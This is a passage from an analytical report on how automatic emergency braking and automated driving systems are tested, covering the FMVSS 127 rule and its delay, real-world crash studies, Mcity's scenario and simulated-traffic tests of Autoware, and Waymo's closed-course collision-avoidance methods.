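That is quick progress, but NHTSA overstated it when it wrote that a tested car was "able to meet the performance requirements". NHTSA itself reported that the best performer hit the braking lead vehicle in three of five tests. The impacts were at about 5 km/h or less, but each one is a failure under the rule.

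Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that doing so in the pedestrian tests would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian braking. The case for the stricter rule depends heavily on whether it causes more false braking.

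Nobody had good data on false braking. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and the Alliance's simulation of the hidden child showed that a car must react within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following it could. NHTSA called the predicted increase in false braking speculative, but acknowledged that it couldn't quantify the problem. In its cost estimate, it assumed that false braking would stay at today's rate. It plans to handle bad cases through recalls, as it has before.

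The steel plate and parked car tests are sensible checks, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes unnecessarily in ordinary driving. Showing with 95% confidence that it does so less than once in 10,000 miles would take about 30,000 miles of driving without any unnecessary braking.

The petitioners also wanted several attempts at each test, such as five successes out of seven. They argued that track surfaces, temperature, brake wear and sensors all vary, and that NHTSA's older brake standard permits repeated stops. The agency replied that the older standard does so because human test drivers need a few tries to get the best performance from the brakes, whereas FMVSS 127 uses a robot for any test that requires pressing the pedal. That explains the older rule, but a robot on the pedal does not remove variation in what the sensors detect. NHTSA was still right to be wary of five out of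 seven, because a car that hits the mannequin in 30% of runs would pass that test about 65% of the time.

The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month at the government's request. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 1, 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and on whether manufacturers can meet the rule. It had rejected the industry's petitions on both subjects two years earlier. The 2029 deadline remains law until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

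Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up the arrival of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### Ratings move faster than the law

Most new American cars already had AEB when NHTSA wrote its rule. In 2016 the agency and IIHS persuaded 20 car makers to promise it on at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that they had met the last target.

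The promise set a low standard. A system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could qualify by hitting the target at 15 mph instead of 25. That reduction is still useful, since it removes 64% of the car's kinetic energy before impact. FMVSS 127, by contrast, requires a car travelling at 50 mph (80 km/h) to avoid contact without any help from the driver.

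In 2024, IIHS replaced its original test with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer to the passenger-car target. IIHS awards grades, so manufacturers have a reason to improve systems that would already pass. A poor grade does not keep a car off the market, but IIHS can revise its tests without years of rulemaking and lawsuits. NHTSA also publishes ratings through its New Car Assessment Program. It planned to add pedestrian braking from model year 2026 but postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

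Euro NCAP, the European rating programme that awards cars up to five stars, works in a similar way, and NHTSA took some cues from it. FMVSS 127's 12-to-40-metre gap behind a braking car and its minimum speed of 10 km/h are consistent with Euro NCAP's tests. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols also include tests that depart from the standard version of each scenario. A system that does well in the standard version may fail when the scene changes slightly. FMVSS 127 varies the speeds, gaps and braking rates but keeps to clean sensors, a dry road and an uncluttered track.

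### Half the rear-end crashes

Measuring AEB's effect on the road requires knowing which crashed cars had it. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA now works with 11 car makers, gets this information from the manufacturers' equipment records. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The non-profit MITRE Corporation did the analysis and matched 7.7 million crashed vehicles across the two sets of records. Of these, 2.1 million had been in a type of crash that one of the systems under study might prevent.

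PARTS uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes that AEB could prevent with crashes that it could not affect, such as being hit from behind. Crash counts alone would mislead, since newer cars with AEB may travel more miles or have more careful drivers. The number of times cars are hit from behind serves as a measure of how much they drive in traffic. If, for every 100 times they are hit from behind, cars without AEB run into the vehicle ahead 100 times and cars with AEB do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%.

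Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in 2021–2023. It was about 4 percentage points smaller for each extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. A second study of the same vehicles, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55.3% reduction in rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries. For the newest models, MITRE put the reduction in rear-end injury crashes as high as 60%.

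The researchers knew only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. If some drivers had turned it off, a working system probably prevents more crashes than these figures suggest. Car makers help direct the studies and have an interest in good results, but they don't write the police reports that the studies rely on.

Automatic emergency braking did well despite its low entry test, partly because many systems were better than the promise required and partly because the test resembled common crashes. In a typical rear-end crash, a car hits the back of another car straight ahead of it, often at modest speed, and the track test uses a target to create nearly the same situation.

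### Pedestrians, and then pedestrians at night

Pedestrian braking has been less effective, and the studies disagree about how much less. PARTS found 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. The injury study estimated a reduction of 8.5%, with 7.9% for moderate or worse injuries and 10.0% for serious or fatal ones. The last estimate is based on few crashes and has a wide margin of error, so it does not show that the system prevents deaths.

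An earlier IIHS study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), found an effect about three times as large. Jessica Cicchino compared cars with and without pedestrian braking among models on which it was optional, using both crashes per insured vehicle year and quasi-induced exposure. The system was associated with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

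The results may differ partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Buyers who pay extra for a safety option may also drive differently around pedestrians. A reasonable estimate of the real benefit is somewhere between the two results, and well below the benefit for rear-end crashes.

The system's effect also differed greatly between conditions. MotorBiscuit reported that Cicchino found a 32% reduction in daylight and 33% under artificial light. She found no evidence that the system worked on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) stated the result for unlit roads more strongly, reporting no difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system.

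More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), so pedestrian braking that failed in the dark could not prevent many of the fatal crashes. IIHS began rating these systems in 2019 but at first tested them only in daylight, so a manufacturer could earn a top rating with a system that was nearly useless on an unlit road at night.

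### How road data changed the tests

IIHS published the finding in February 2022 and petitioned NHTSA the next month to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark. In August it introduced its own night test. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating of superior, and more than half got a basic score or no credit. These results matched the crash data, and track tests could have shown the same problem years earlier if they had been run in the dark.

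NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal that led to FMVSS 127, discussed a petition on performance in the dark and listed darkness among its key findings. The final rule includes night tests with dipped and full beam headlights. These are among the tests that model year 2025 cars still have difficulty passing, and low light is one reason NHTSA wants to delay the rule. No manufacturer has to pass the night tests yet, more than four years after IIHS published its finding.

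### Whether a better score means fewer crashes

AEB prevents crashes, but that does not show that a car with a better track score is safer. PARTS examined this by grouping cars by their results in NHTSA's rating tests, including one in which a car traveling at 45 mph approaches a target moving at 20 mph, and estimating AEB's effect for each group. Its summary of key findings reports differences by model year and vehicle weight, but none by track score.

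Such differences are hard to measure. Each score applies to a whole model, and models also differ in weight, headlamps, age and drivers. When nearly every car passes an easy test, researchers have few failing cars to compare with the passing ones. Harder tests distinguish better between cars, but researchers must wait several years for enough crash data.

The indirect evidence is better. Systems improved in track tests over the same years that their effect on rear-end crashes grew. They also did poorly in track tests in the dark, where they showed no benefit on the road. Both patterns suggest that track results reflect performance on the road, though neither proves that a car one grade higher will have fewer crashes. Other equipment on cars also changed over those years, and IIHS first rated cars at night after the study that found no benefit in the dark. A bad night rating is a good reason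 for a buyer to distrust the system at night, but a small difference between two good ratings probably means little.

### What the tests still leave out

FMVSS 127 leaves some of the gaps that Cicchino found. The test vehicle always approaches in a straight line, so the rule does not test a car turning across a pedestrian's path. Its pedestrian tests go up to only 65 km/h (40 mph), but the systems showed no effect on 50 mph roads. The test in which a child steps out takes place only in daylight. The standard has no cyclist or motorcycle targets and no tests in rain or fog. IIHS fills part of the gap with motorcycle and semitrailer targets, neither of which looks much like the back of a passenger car.

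Pedestrians' clothing also affects how well automatic emergency braking works. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards a crossing mannequin, varying its clothes and the road lighting. Some outfits had reflective strips like those road workers wear. These strips make a person much easier for a human driver to see, but they did not reliably help the Honda and Mazda systems and may have made them perform worse. The Subaru usually stopped. A test with only one ordinary outfit would not have shown this.

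Regulators should probably add tests with turning cars and with children at night. But each new test takes track time, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing a single crossing pedestrian with five outfits, four light levels, three kinds of weather and six speeds would take 360 runs, without repeats.

### Why a driverless car needs more than this

AEB's record suggests that narrow track tests can help reduce crashes. Manufacturers built systems that could brake for a dummy car, and rear-end crashes fell by about half. That result doesn't carry over to an automated driving system (ADS), because AEB backs up a human driver who has usually dealt with the danger already.

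Suppose a driver fails to brake in time in one of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped car, and AEB prevents half of the resulting crashes. A driver with AEB would then crash once in 2,000 encounters, and the system would be considered a success. An automated driving system that braked in time in only half of its encounters would crash in 500 of every 1,000. To match the driver with AEB, it would have to brake in time in 99.95% of encounters, and demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 test runs without a crash for this one type of encounter.

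The tests also leave out much of what an ADS is supposed to do. In FMVSS 127, the driver holds a constant speed past the parked cars until the system reacts to the child. A careful driver would slow down on seeing the parked cars, and an ADS that did the same might never need to brake hard. An ADS with excellent emergency braking could still drive too fast in places where people step out. Testing an ADS therefore means letting it choose its own speed and position, and judging those choices as well as its emergency braking.

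Road data revealed AEB's weakness in the dark, but waiting for such data would be more dangerous with an ADS. Drivers with AEB were no worse off on unlit roads than drivers without it. If an ADS failed to detect pedestrians on unlit roads, no human driver would be there to brake, and people would be hit while researchers waited for enough crashes to be sure. Researchers would also have fewer vehicles to study. PARTS had data on 98 million vehicles, including many older models without AEB for comparison, but still could not precisely measure the effect on serious and fatal pedestrian crashes.

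## Mcity: a driving test for automated vehicles

Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town in Ann Arbor, has developed a two-part test that lets an automated driving system (ADS) choose its own speed and path. Mcity's director, Henry Liu, led the work. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts. In the Driver Licensing Test, the vehicle faces a fixed list of scenarios. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives laps among simulated traffic, and the testers estimate how often it would crash.

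Mcity designed both parts for outside testers who have no access to a company's software. For the licensing test, they attach only a positioning unit to the vehicle and judge how it drives.

### Fourteen scenarios

The scenarios come from the ABC Test that Peng and McCarthy proposed for Mcity in 2019. ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, behavior competence and corner cases. For the behavior competence part, Mcity listed 50 scenarios and chose 35 for early work. Liu's team selected 14 from that library for its study. These include following another car, cut-ins, cars drifting out of their lanes, turns at junctions, roundabouts, a badly parked car, a traffic light, and pedestrians crossing with and without a crosswalk.

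The 2025 preprint reported that these scenarios cover 71.5% of the crash types seen in urban driving. In October 2026 the team published a revised version as two papers and renamed the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test. The second paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure. The crash types in the test made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in 2021 in Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor.

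Both figures count categories of crash. A rear-end crash on a snowy freeway at night counts as covered because one scenario involves following another car, even though the study assumes daylight, sunny or cloudy weather, and a 30 mph speed limit. The share of real crashes that resemble a test case must be lower, perhaps much lower.

### A cut-in, from recordings to test cases

To design the cut-in scenario, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. Each test case is defined by the gap between the two cars when the car cutting in starts to move sideways, and by the difference in their speeds. The car cutting in changes lanes along a smooth curve at constant speed and does not react to the vehicle under test. This behavior is less realistic than a human driver's, but a robotic platform on a track can repeat it.

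The team then calculates how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. In a simplified version that ignores the time the lane change takes, a vehicle closing at speed Δv on a car d metres ahead must brake at Δv²/2d. For a car cutting in 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) slower, the gap determines the risk level:

| Gap | Braking needed | Risk level | Range for that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.3 m/s² | Trivial | Below 0.27 m/s² |
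| 12 m | 1.3 m/s² | Low | 0.27–1.96 m/s² |
| 4 m | 3.9 m/s² | Medium | 1.96–4.41 m/s² |
| 3 m | 5.1 m/s² | High | 4.41–7.06 m/s² |
| 2 m | 7.7 m/s² | Infeasible | Above 7.06 m/s² |

The boundaries come from the 2026 version and are mostly based on how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. About 10% of drivers braked harder than 1.96 m/s², and 1% braked harder than 4.41 m/s². The last boundary is the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Because the recordings show only how hard drivers needed to brake, and they might have been able to brake harder, a high-risk case is rare in traffic but not necessarily one that an ordinary driver couldn't handle.

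The testers skip trivial and infeasible cases and choose more high-risk ones. They run each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, its scenario and the whole test. The 2026 version has 36 cut-in cases, or 108 runs.

### Six passes out of fourteen, but not the same six

The team ran the licensing test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS that many researchers use. The abstract of the 2025 preprint gives the result as 6 passes out of 14, while the introduction gives 8. The results table lists six passes and eight failures, so the introduction is wrong. The 2026 version also reports six passes, but four of the scenarios changed sides:

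| Scenario | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | Fail (14 of 46 cases) | Pass (36 cases) |
| A car drifts over from a lane going the same way | Fail (7 of 46 cases) | Pass (36 cases) |
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | Pass (53 cases) | Fail (collisions in 2.6% of runs) |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | Pass (40 cases) | Fail (collisions in 6.7% of runs) |

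The team changed the number of cases in three of these scenarios, but the roundabout test had 40 both times. Newly chosen cases, a different build of Autoware or changes to the simulation could each explain the difference. A regulator could not rely on such a certificate unless it specified the cases, the software build and the version of the simulation.

The pass mark also allows some poor driving, because only collisions count. In the 2026 tests, Autoware followed the car ahead at a gap of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, when 0.9 to 2.2 seconds is normal, and still passed the test. It also passed the test with the drifting car, although in 31 of 108 runs its front end drew level with the other car's rear before the two separated. Liu and colleagues now grade each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the grades do not affect whether a vehicle passes.

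Some of the failures were basic. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, Autoware never steered aside, and 109 of the 153 runs ended in a collision. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs. In one of the 2025 cases, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres ahead and the team rated the risk as low, but Autoware braked late and too gently.

### Making traffic dangerous, then correcting for it

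A fixed list of scenarios cannot show how often a vehicle will crash, and crashes are too rare in normal traffic to count without driving an enormous distance. The Driving Intelligence Test therefore uses importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events common in the test and then reduces their weight in the result.

The test starts with a simulation of normal traffic on a digital copy of Mcity, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Standard models control how virtual drivers follow one another and change lanes. Drivers controlled by these models never crash, so the team added human error by giving each driver a small chance, at each moment, of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while. The team adjusted these chances until the simulation's crash rate per mile and mix of crash types were similar to those in Michigan's records for 2016–2021.

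The software then makes this traffic more dangerous. It finds the virtual car most likely to cause a crash with the vehicle under test and greatly raises the probability of that car's dangerous moves. The other cars keep driving normally.

Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021, and the settings in the Mcity assessment follow that method. In their 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, they trained the virtual drivers by trial and error, using only the moments when a crash was possible. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

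To recover the crash rate in normal traffic, the testers give every run a weight. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the standard formula:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and I is 1 if run xᵢ ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. P(x) is the probability of the sequence of events in run x in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the dangerous version. A run that the testers made 1,000 times more likely has a weight of 1/1,000.

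For example, suppose another driver runs a red light in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the ADS fails to avoid a crash in half of those. The true rate is then 1 crash in 20,000 crossings. The Mcity settings multiply the probability of a predicted collision by 3,000, but cap the result at 0.1 for junctions. Applied to the red-light runner, the multiplication gives 0.3, so the cap applies and the other driver runs the light in 1 of 10 crossings. The estimate then works like this:

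1. In 1,000 simulated crossings, about 100 drivers run the light and 50 crashes follow.
2. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001.
3. The 50 weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 1,000 crossings gives 0.00005, or 1 crash in 20,000.

Normal traffic would produce 50 crashes in about a million crossings. Crossings in which nobody runs the light have a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11. If the ADS crashed in one of those through its own mistake, that crash would count more than 1,000 times as much as a provoked one.

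### One crash every 330 miles

Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The human rate, taken from the Michigan records, is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles. Autoware therefore crashed about 1,000 times as often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate is weak evidence about robotaxis already in service.

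The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had missed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an entering car and then froze. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. It also kept going when it had priority but the other car clearly wasn't going to yield.

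The roundabout bug, which appeared only when the two cars were in one particular relative position, also raises a problem for the licensing test. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a clean record by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. For cut-ins, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Their 95% confidence level depends on that assumption, whereas the formula for clean runs needs only a count of independent, randomly drawn runs. Neighbouring cases usually have similar results when braking distance decides the outcome, but a software bug can cause a failure in one case without causing one in a neighbouring case.

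### Virtual cars on a real road

All the Autoware results so far come from simulation. The team also took two real vehicles onto the Mcity track, mainly to show that both tests can work there.

The first was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise. It faced two scenarios from the licensing test. In one, a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other, a dummy child stepped into the road away from a crosswalk. Both dummies were soft targets on robotic platforms. The team calculated the risk levels from the Tesla's normal speed on that road, which was 20 mph.

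The Tesla passed all five cases in each scenario, including at least one at each risk level. Autoware had collided in 56% and 79% of simulated runs in the same two scenarios. Even if the cases were drawn at random, passing all five would show with 95% confidence only that a system succeeds more than 55% of the time. Autoware failed on left turns with a 2.6% collision rate, but a system with that rate would pass five cases 88% of the time. A full licensing test has 783 cases and 2,349 runs, which would take about 390 hours on a track at ten minutes per run.

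The second vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, gave a demonstration of the Driving Intelligence Test. Filling the streets with dummy cars would require far too many robotic platforms, so Mcity mixes a real car with virtual traffic:

1. A computer simulates traffic on a digital copy of the track, with traffic lights that match the real ones.
2. The real car continuously reports its position. It appears in the simulation as one more vehicle, so the virtual drivers can react to it.
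3. The computer sends the positions and speeds of the virtual vehicles to the real car.
4. Software either draws the virtual vehicles into the images from the car's camera or gives the ADS a list of where they are.

Someone standing by the road would see a car brake on an empty street. The altered images test both whether the ADS recognises other vehicles and how it responds to them. The list tests only its decisions, and the team used the list for the Lincoln. In the run the team described in detail, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but still hit it.

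| Test | Setting | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing test, Autoware | Simulation | 783 cases, three runs each (2026) | Passed 6 of 14 scenarios |
| Intelligence test, Autoware | Simulation | About 3,500 laps | 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile |
| Licensing test, Tesla | Track with soft targets | 10 cases in 2 scenarios | No collisions |
| Intelligence test, Autoware in a Lincoln | Track with virtual traffic | Several laps | Virtual crashes, but no estimated rate |

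The Lincoln had crashes like those in the simulation. This suggests that real brakes, steering and delays did not greatly change the system's behaviour. The same software produced the traffic in both settings, so the result does not show that the traffic was realistic.

### What "unbiased" means here

Liu's team describes its estimated crash rate as unbiased, which in statistics means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Importance sampling achieves this for the simulated traffic as long as every crash that could happen in the normal version can also happen in the dangerous version.

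Meeting that condition takes some care because the software uses a model of a human driver to judge which moves are dangerous, and Autoware may crash where a human would not. Liu and colleagues describe mixing dangerous behaviour with normal behaviour, which would keep every move possible. However, their printed formula for the dangerous car includes only the dangerous behaviour. Taken literally, it would exclude any move that is harmless according to the human-driver model. The code may well do what the text describes, and the team could check this without much computing. Autoware crashes so often that 10,000 simulated miles of normal traffic should produce about 30 crashes, enough for a rough comparison with the weighted estimate.

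A larger problem is that the weights correct only for changes the testers made on purpose, not for errors in the model of normal traffic. If real drivers ran the red light in the earlier example once in 2,000 crossings instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate would be five times as high, but the estimate would still be 1 in 20,000. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

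The main evidence for the traffic model is that its virtual human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. But the team had tuned the model to those records, so the match shows mostly that the tuning worked. Predicting the crash rate of a town whose data wasn't used in the tuning would be a much stronger test. The team also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

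A simulation that matched human crash records perfectly could still misjudge an ADS. The records show how people crash around other human drivers, who rarely stop for no visible reason. If the virtual drivers are better than real ones at avoiding a car that brakes unexpectedly, an overcautious ADS will seem safer than it is.

Other choices affect the comparison with humans. The simulation gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so errors by its cameras and laser scanners could not cause a crash. Liu and colleagues also left out laps in which the vehicle got stuck, although a stuck car is a hazard on a real road. Both choices probably make Autoware look better. But the simulation also counted impacts below 5 mph, many of which would not appear in the police reports behind Michigan's figures. The statewide human rate also includes freeway miles, which have fewer conflicts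 than a lap full of junctions.

Even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of five or ten, Autoware would still be far worse than a human driver. The same error would matter much more for a good system. If the test put an ADS at half the human crash rate and the model was wrong by a factor of five, the true rate could be two and a half times the human one. The intelligence test is therefore better at rejecting a bad system than at certifying a good one. Finding bugs depends less on the traffic model, since a car that freezes in a roundabout has a fault however often the situation arises.

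### Who uses the assessment

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to require either test. The clearest case of a company using them is May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles. In November 2023, it took a vehicle to Mcity that was identical to those planned for Detroit, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). The City of Detroit (2024) described further tests at the American Center for Mobility as part of the same sequence. May Mobility told METRO Magazine that its vehicles had gone through the Mcity program before the service began. The vehicle's scores do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how well it did or whether a poor result would have stopped the project.

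Other companies have tried at least the first part, the licensing test. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, Liu and Mcity's managing director, Greg McGuire, wrote that "a range of commercial autonomous vehicle systems" had taken it and that it had exposed several deficiencies that required software changes. They named no companies and gave no results. Both men run the organisation that developed the test, so independent results would be more convincing.

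Liu has also campaigned for a national version of the test. Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reported the call in 2024. Congress has so far taken up a broader bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, which might prevent a state from requiring the Mcity test on its own.

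The Mcity test could be used sooner in California. The state's new rules require a safety case for a permit, and its Department of Motor Vehicles may bring in outside technical help to assess it, according to Inside Global Tech. A manufacturer could include Mcity results in its evidence, or the department could ask an outside tester to run some of the scenarios.

Companies have little reason to volunteer for the full licensing test as it stands. An ADS that avoided a collision in 99.9% of runs would have less than a 10% chance of completing all 2,349 without a collision. A regulator adopting the test would probably have to allow occasional collisions in the hardest cases or set a separate pass mark for each risk level.

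## Waymo: a company's own closed-course tests and its record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests its cars on private tracks, writes its own test cases and sets its own pass mark. Its cars have also driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can compare those tests with the cars' record on the road.

### An old air base and a desert proving ground

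Waymo's older track is Castle, a former air force base in Merced County, California. Waymo (2020) described a 113-acre site with wide avenues, suburban driveways, roundabouts and a railway crossing. Crews stage situations that cars rarely encounter, such as a person stepping out of a portable toilet into the street, or rubbish falling off the truck ahead. By 2020 they had a library of more than 40,000 scenarios.

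Engineers can create hundreds of simulated variations of a run at Castle. They also take scenes the system has already handled in simulation and stage them on the track to check the simulator's accuracy.

In June 2026 Waymo bought a much bigger site in Arizona, a former Chrysler proving ground of nearly 5,500 acres, for $220 million (Vanek, 2026, *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*). The seller was a holding company of Apple, which had used the site for its cancelled car project (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The city course alone covers 115 acres, about as much as all of Castle. The site also has a four-mile oval, a vehicle-handling area and a freeway course (Electrek, 2026). Waymo plans to use it for driverless runs, tests of steering and braking control, and staff training.

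### Where the test cases come from

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo published its method for testing emergencies and explained how it had applied the method before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Those services ran on roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph and did not use freeways. The method covers only conflicts that someone else starts, such as another driver running a red light. Waymo uses other methods to examine sensor failures.

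Engineers begin with a structured vocabulary of road users, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals. They combine these terms and drop any combination that cannot lead to a conflict or cannot occur in the operational design domain (ODD). They then check the remaining combinations against police crash records, recordings of human drivers in crashes and near-crashes, and data from Waymo's cars, which also provide realistic speeds and accelerations.

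Road testing revealed gaps in the database. When a test driver took over from the automated driving system (ADS), Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Its staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and 106 of them (25%) had no match in the database. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way the database didn't include. Waymo added the missing cases, but a quarter is a large share for a database built from so many sources.

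Most test cases start on a track. Test drivers act out the scene with safe margins in real vehicles while another car records it with its sensors. A mannequin replaces any person who would be in danger. Engineers then change the positions or speeds of the other road users in the recording until the situation becomes urgent. They build other cases from recordings made on public roads. If a scene is too fast for the track, or involves something the track lacks, such as a light rail train, they generate the sensor data artificially.

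### A driver who never looks away

Waymo compares its ADS with a model of a human driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". The model driver is sober and is already looking at the danger when it begins. Its response time follows a straight line fitted to recordings of real drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane has a long ramp-up time, so the modeled reaction comes later than it would for a sudden swerve. Waymo makes the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*, and sets it lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

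Waymo then runs the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out, and sometimes looks away from the road, so no human drives as well as the model. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the serious injury risk by 84%.

Waymo sorts the test cases into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. To pass, the ADS must do at least as well as the model in every group, in both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. It must also do so for all vehicle conflicts combined, and for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event when the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a collision with a child on foot.

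The engineers concentrate on cases of middling difficulty, because a case in which the model always or never crashes cannot distinguish a good driver from a poor one. They test each group of cases by slowing the model's reactions, and add cases if the slower model does not crash significantly more often. The result, unlike that of Mcity's intelligence test, does not estimate a crash rate, because the engineers do not weight cases by how often they occur in traffic.

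### One pedestrian leaves a crowd

In Waymo's data, scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran a service. Its engineers therefore wrote test cases in which someone suddenly breaks away from a crowd into the car's path. They varied the place (mid-block or at a crosswalk), the car's manoeuvre (straight on or turning), and whether one person or several crossed. Crews staged at least one of these scenes on a closed course.

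The scoring is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and that any driver brakes at 8 m/s² and does not swerve. Stopping then takes 11.2 metres, plus the distance covered before braking starts:

| Driver | Response time | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.8 s | 22.0 m | Hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h |
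| Faster ADS | 0.5 s | 17.9 m | Stops 2.1 m short |
| Slower ADS | 1.0 s | 24.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h |

This one case does not make the slower ADS fail. The ADS and the model each count as having one collision, though the ADS's harder impact may also count against it as a serious injury event. If the group has 400 cases and the model hits someone in 60 of them, the ADS may hit someone in up to 60, not necessarily the same ones. Some allowance like this is fair because the model picks its manoeuvre with hindsight, but it means that a consistent weakness with crowds could go unnoticed in a larger group of pedestrian cases.

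### What Waymo simulated and what it staged

Waymo ran more than 13,000 test cases for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists and 52% with vehicles. Its automated driving system met the pass mark in every group. All of the scores come from simulation, including those for cases that crews recorded on a track.

| Work | Setting | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored test cases | Simulation | Over 13,000 | Passed in all 35 groups |
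| Check of the simulator | Track, with soft targets | About 70 cases per launch | Simulator gave a conservative collision count |
| Safety rating tests | Track, with soft targets | Nine types of test | No contact |

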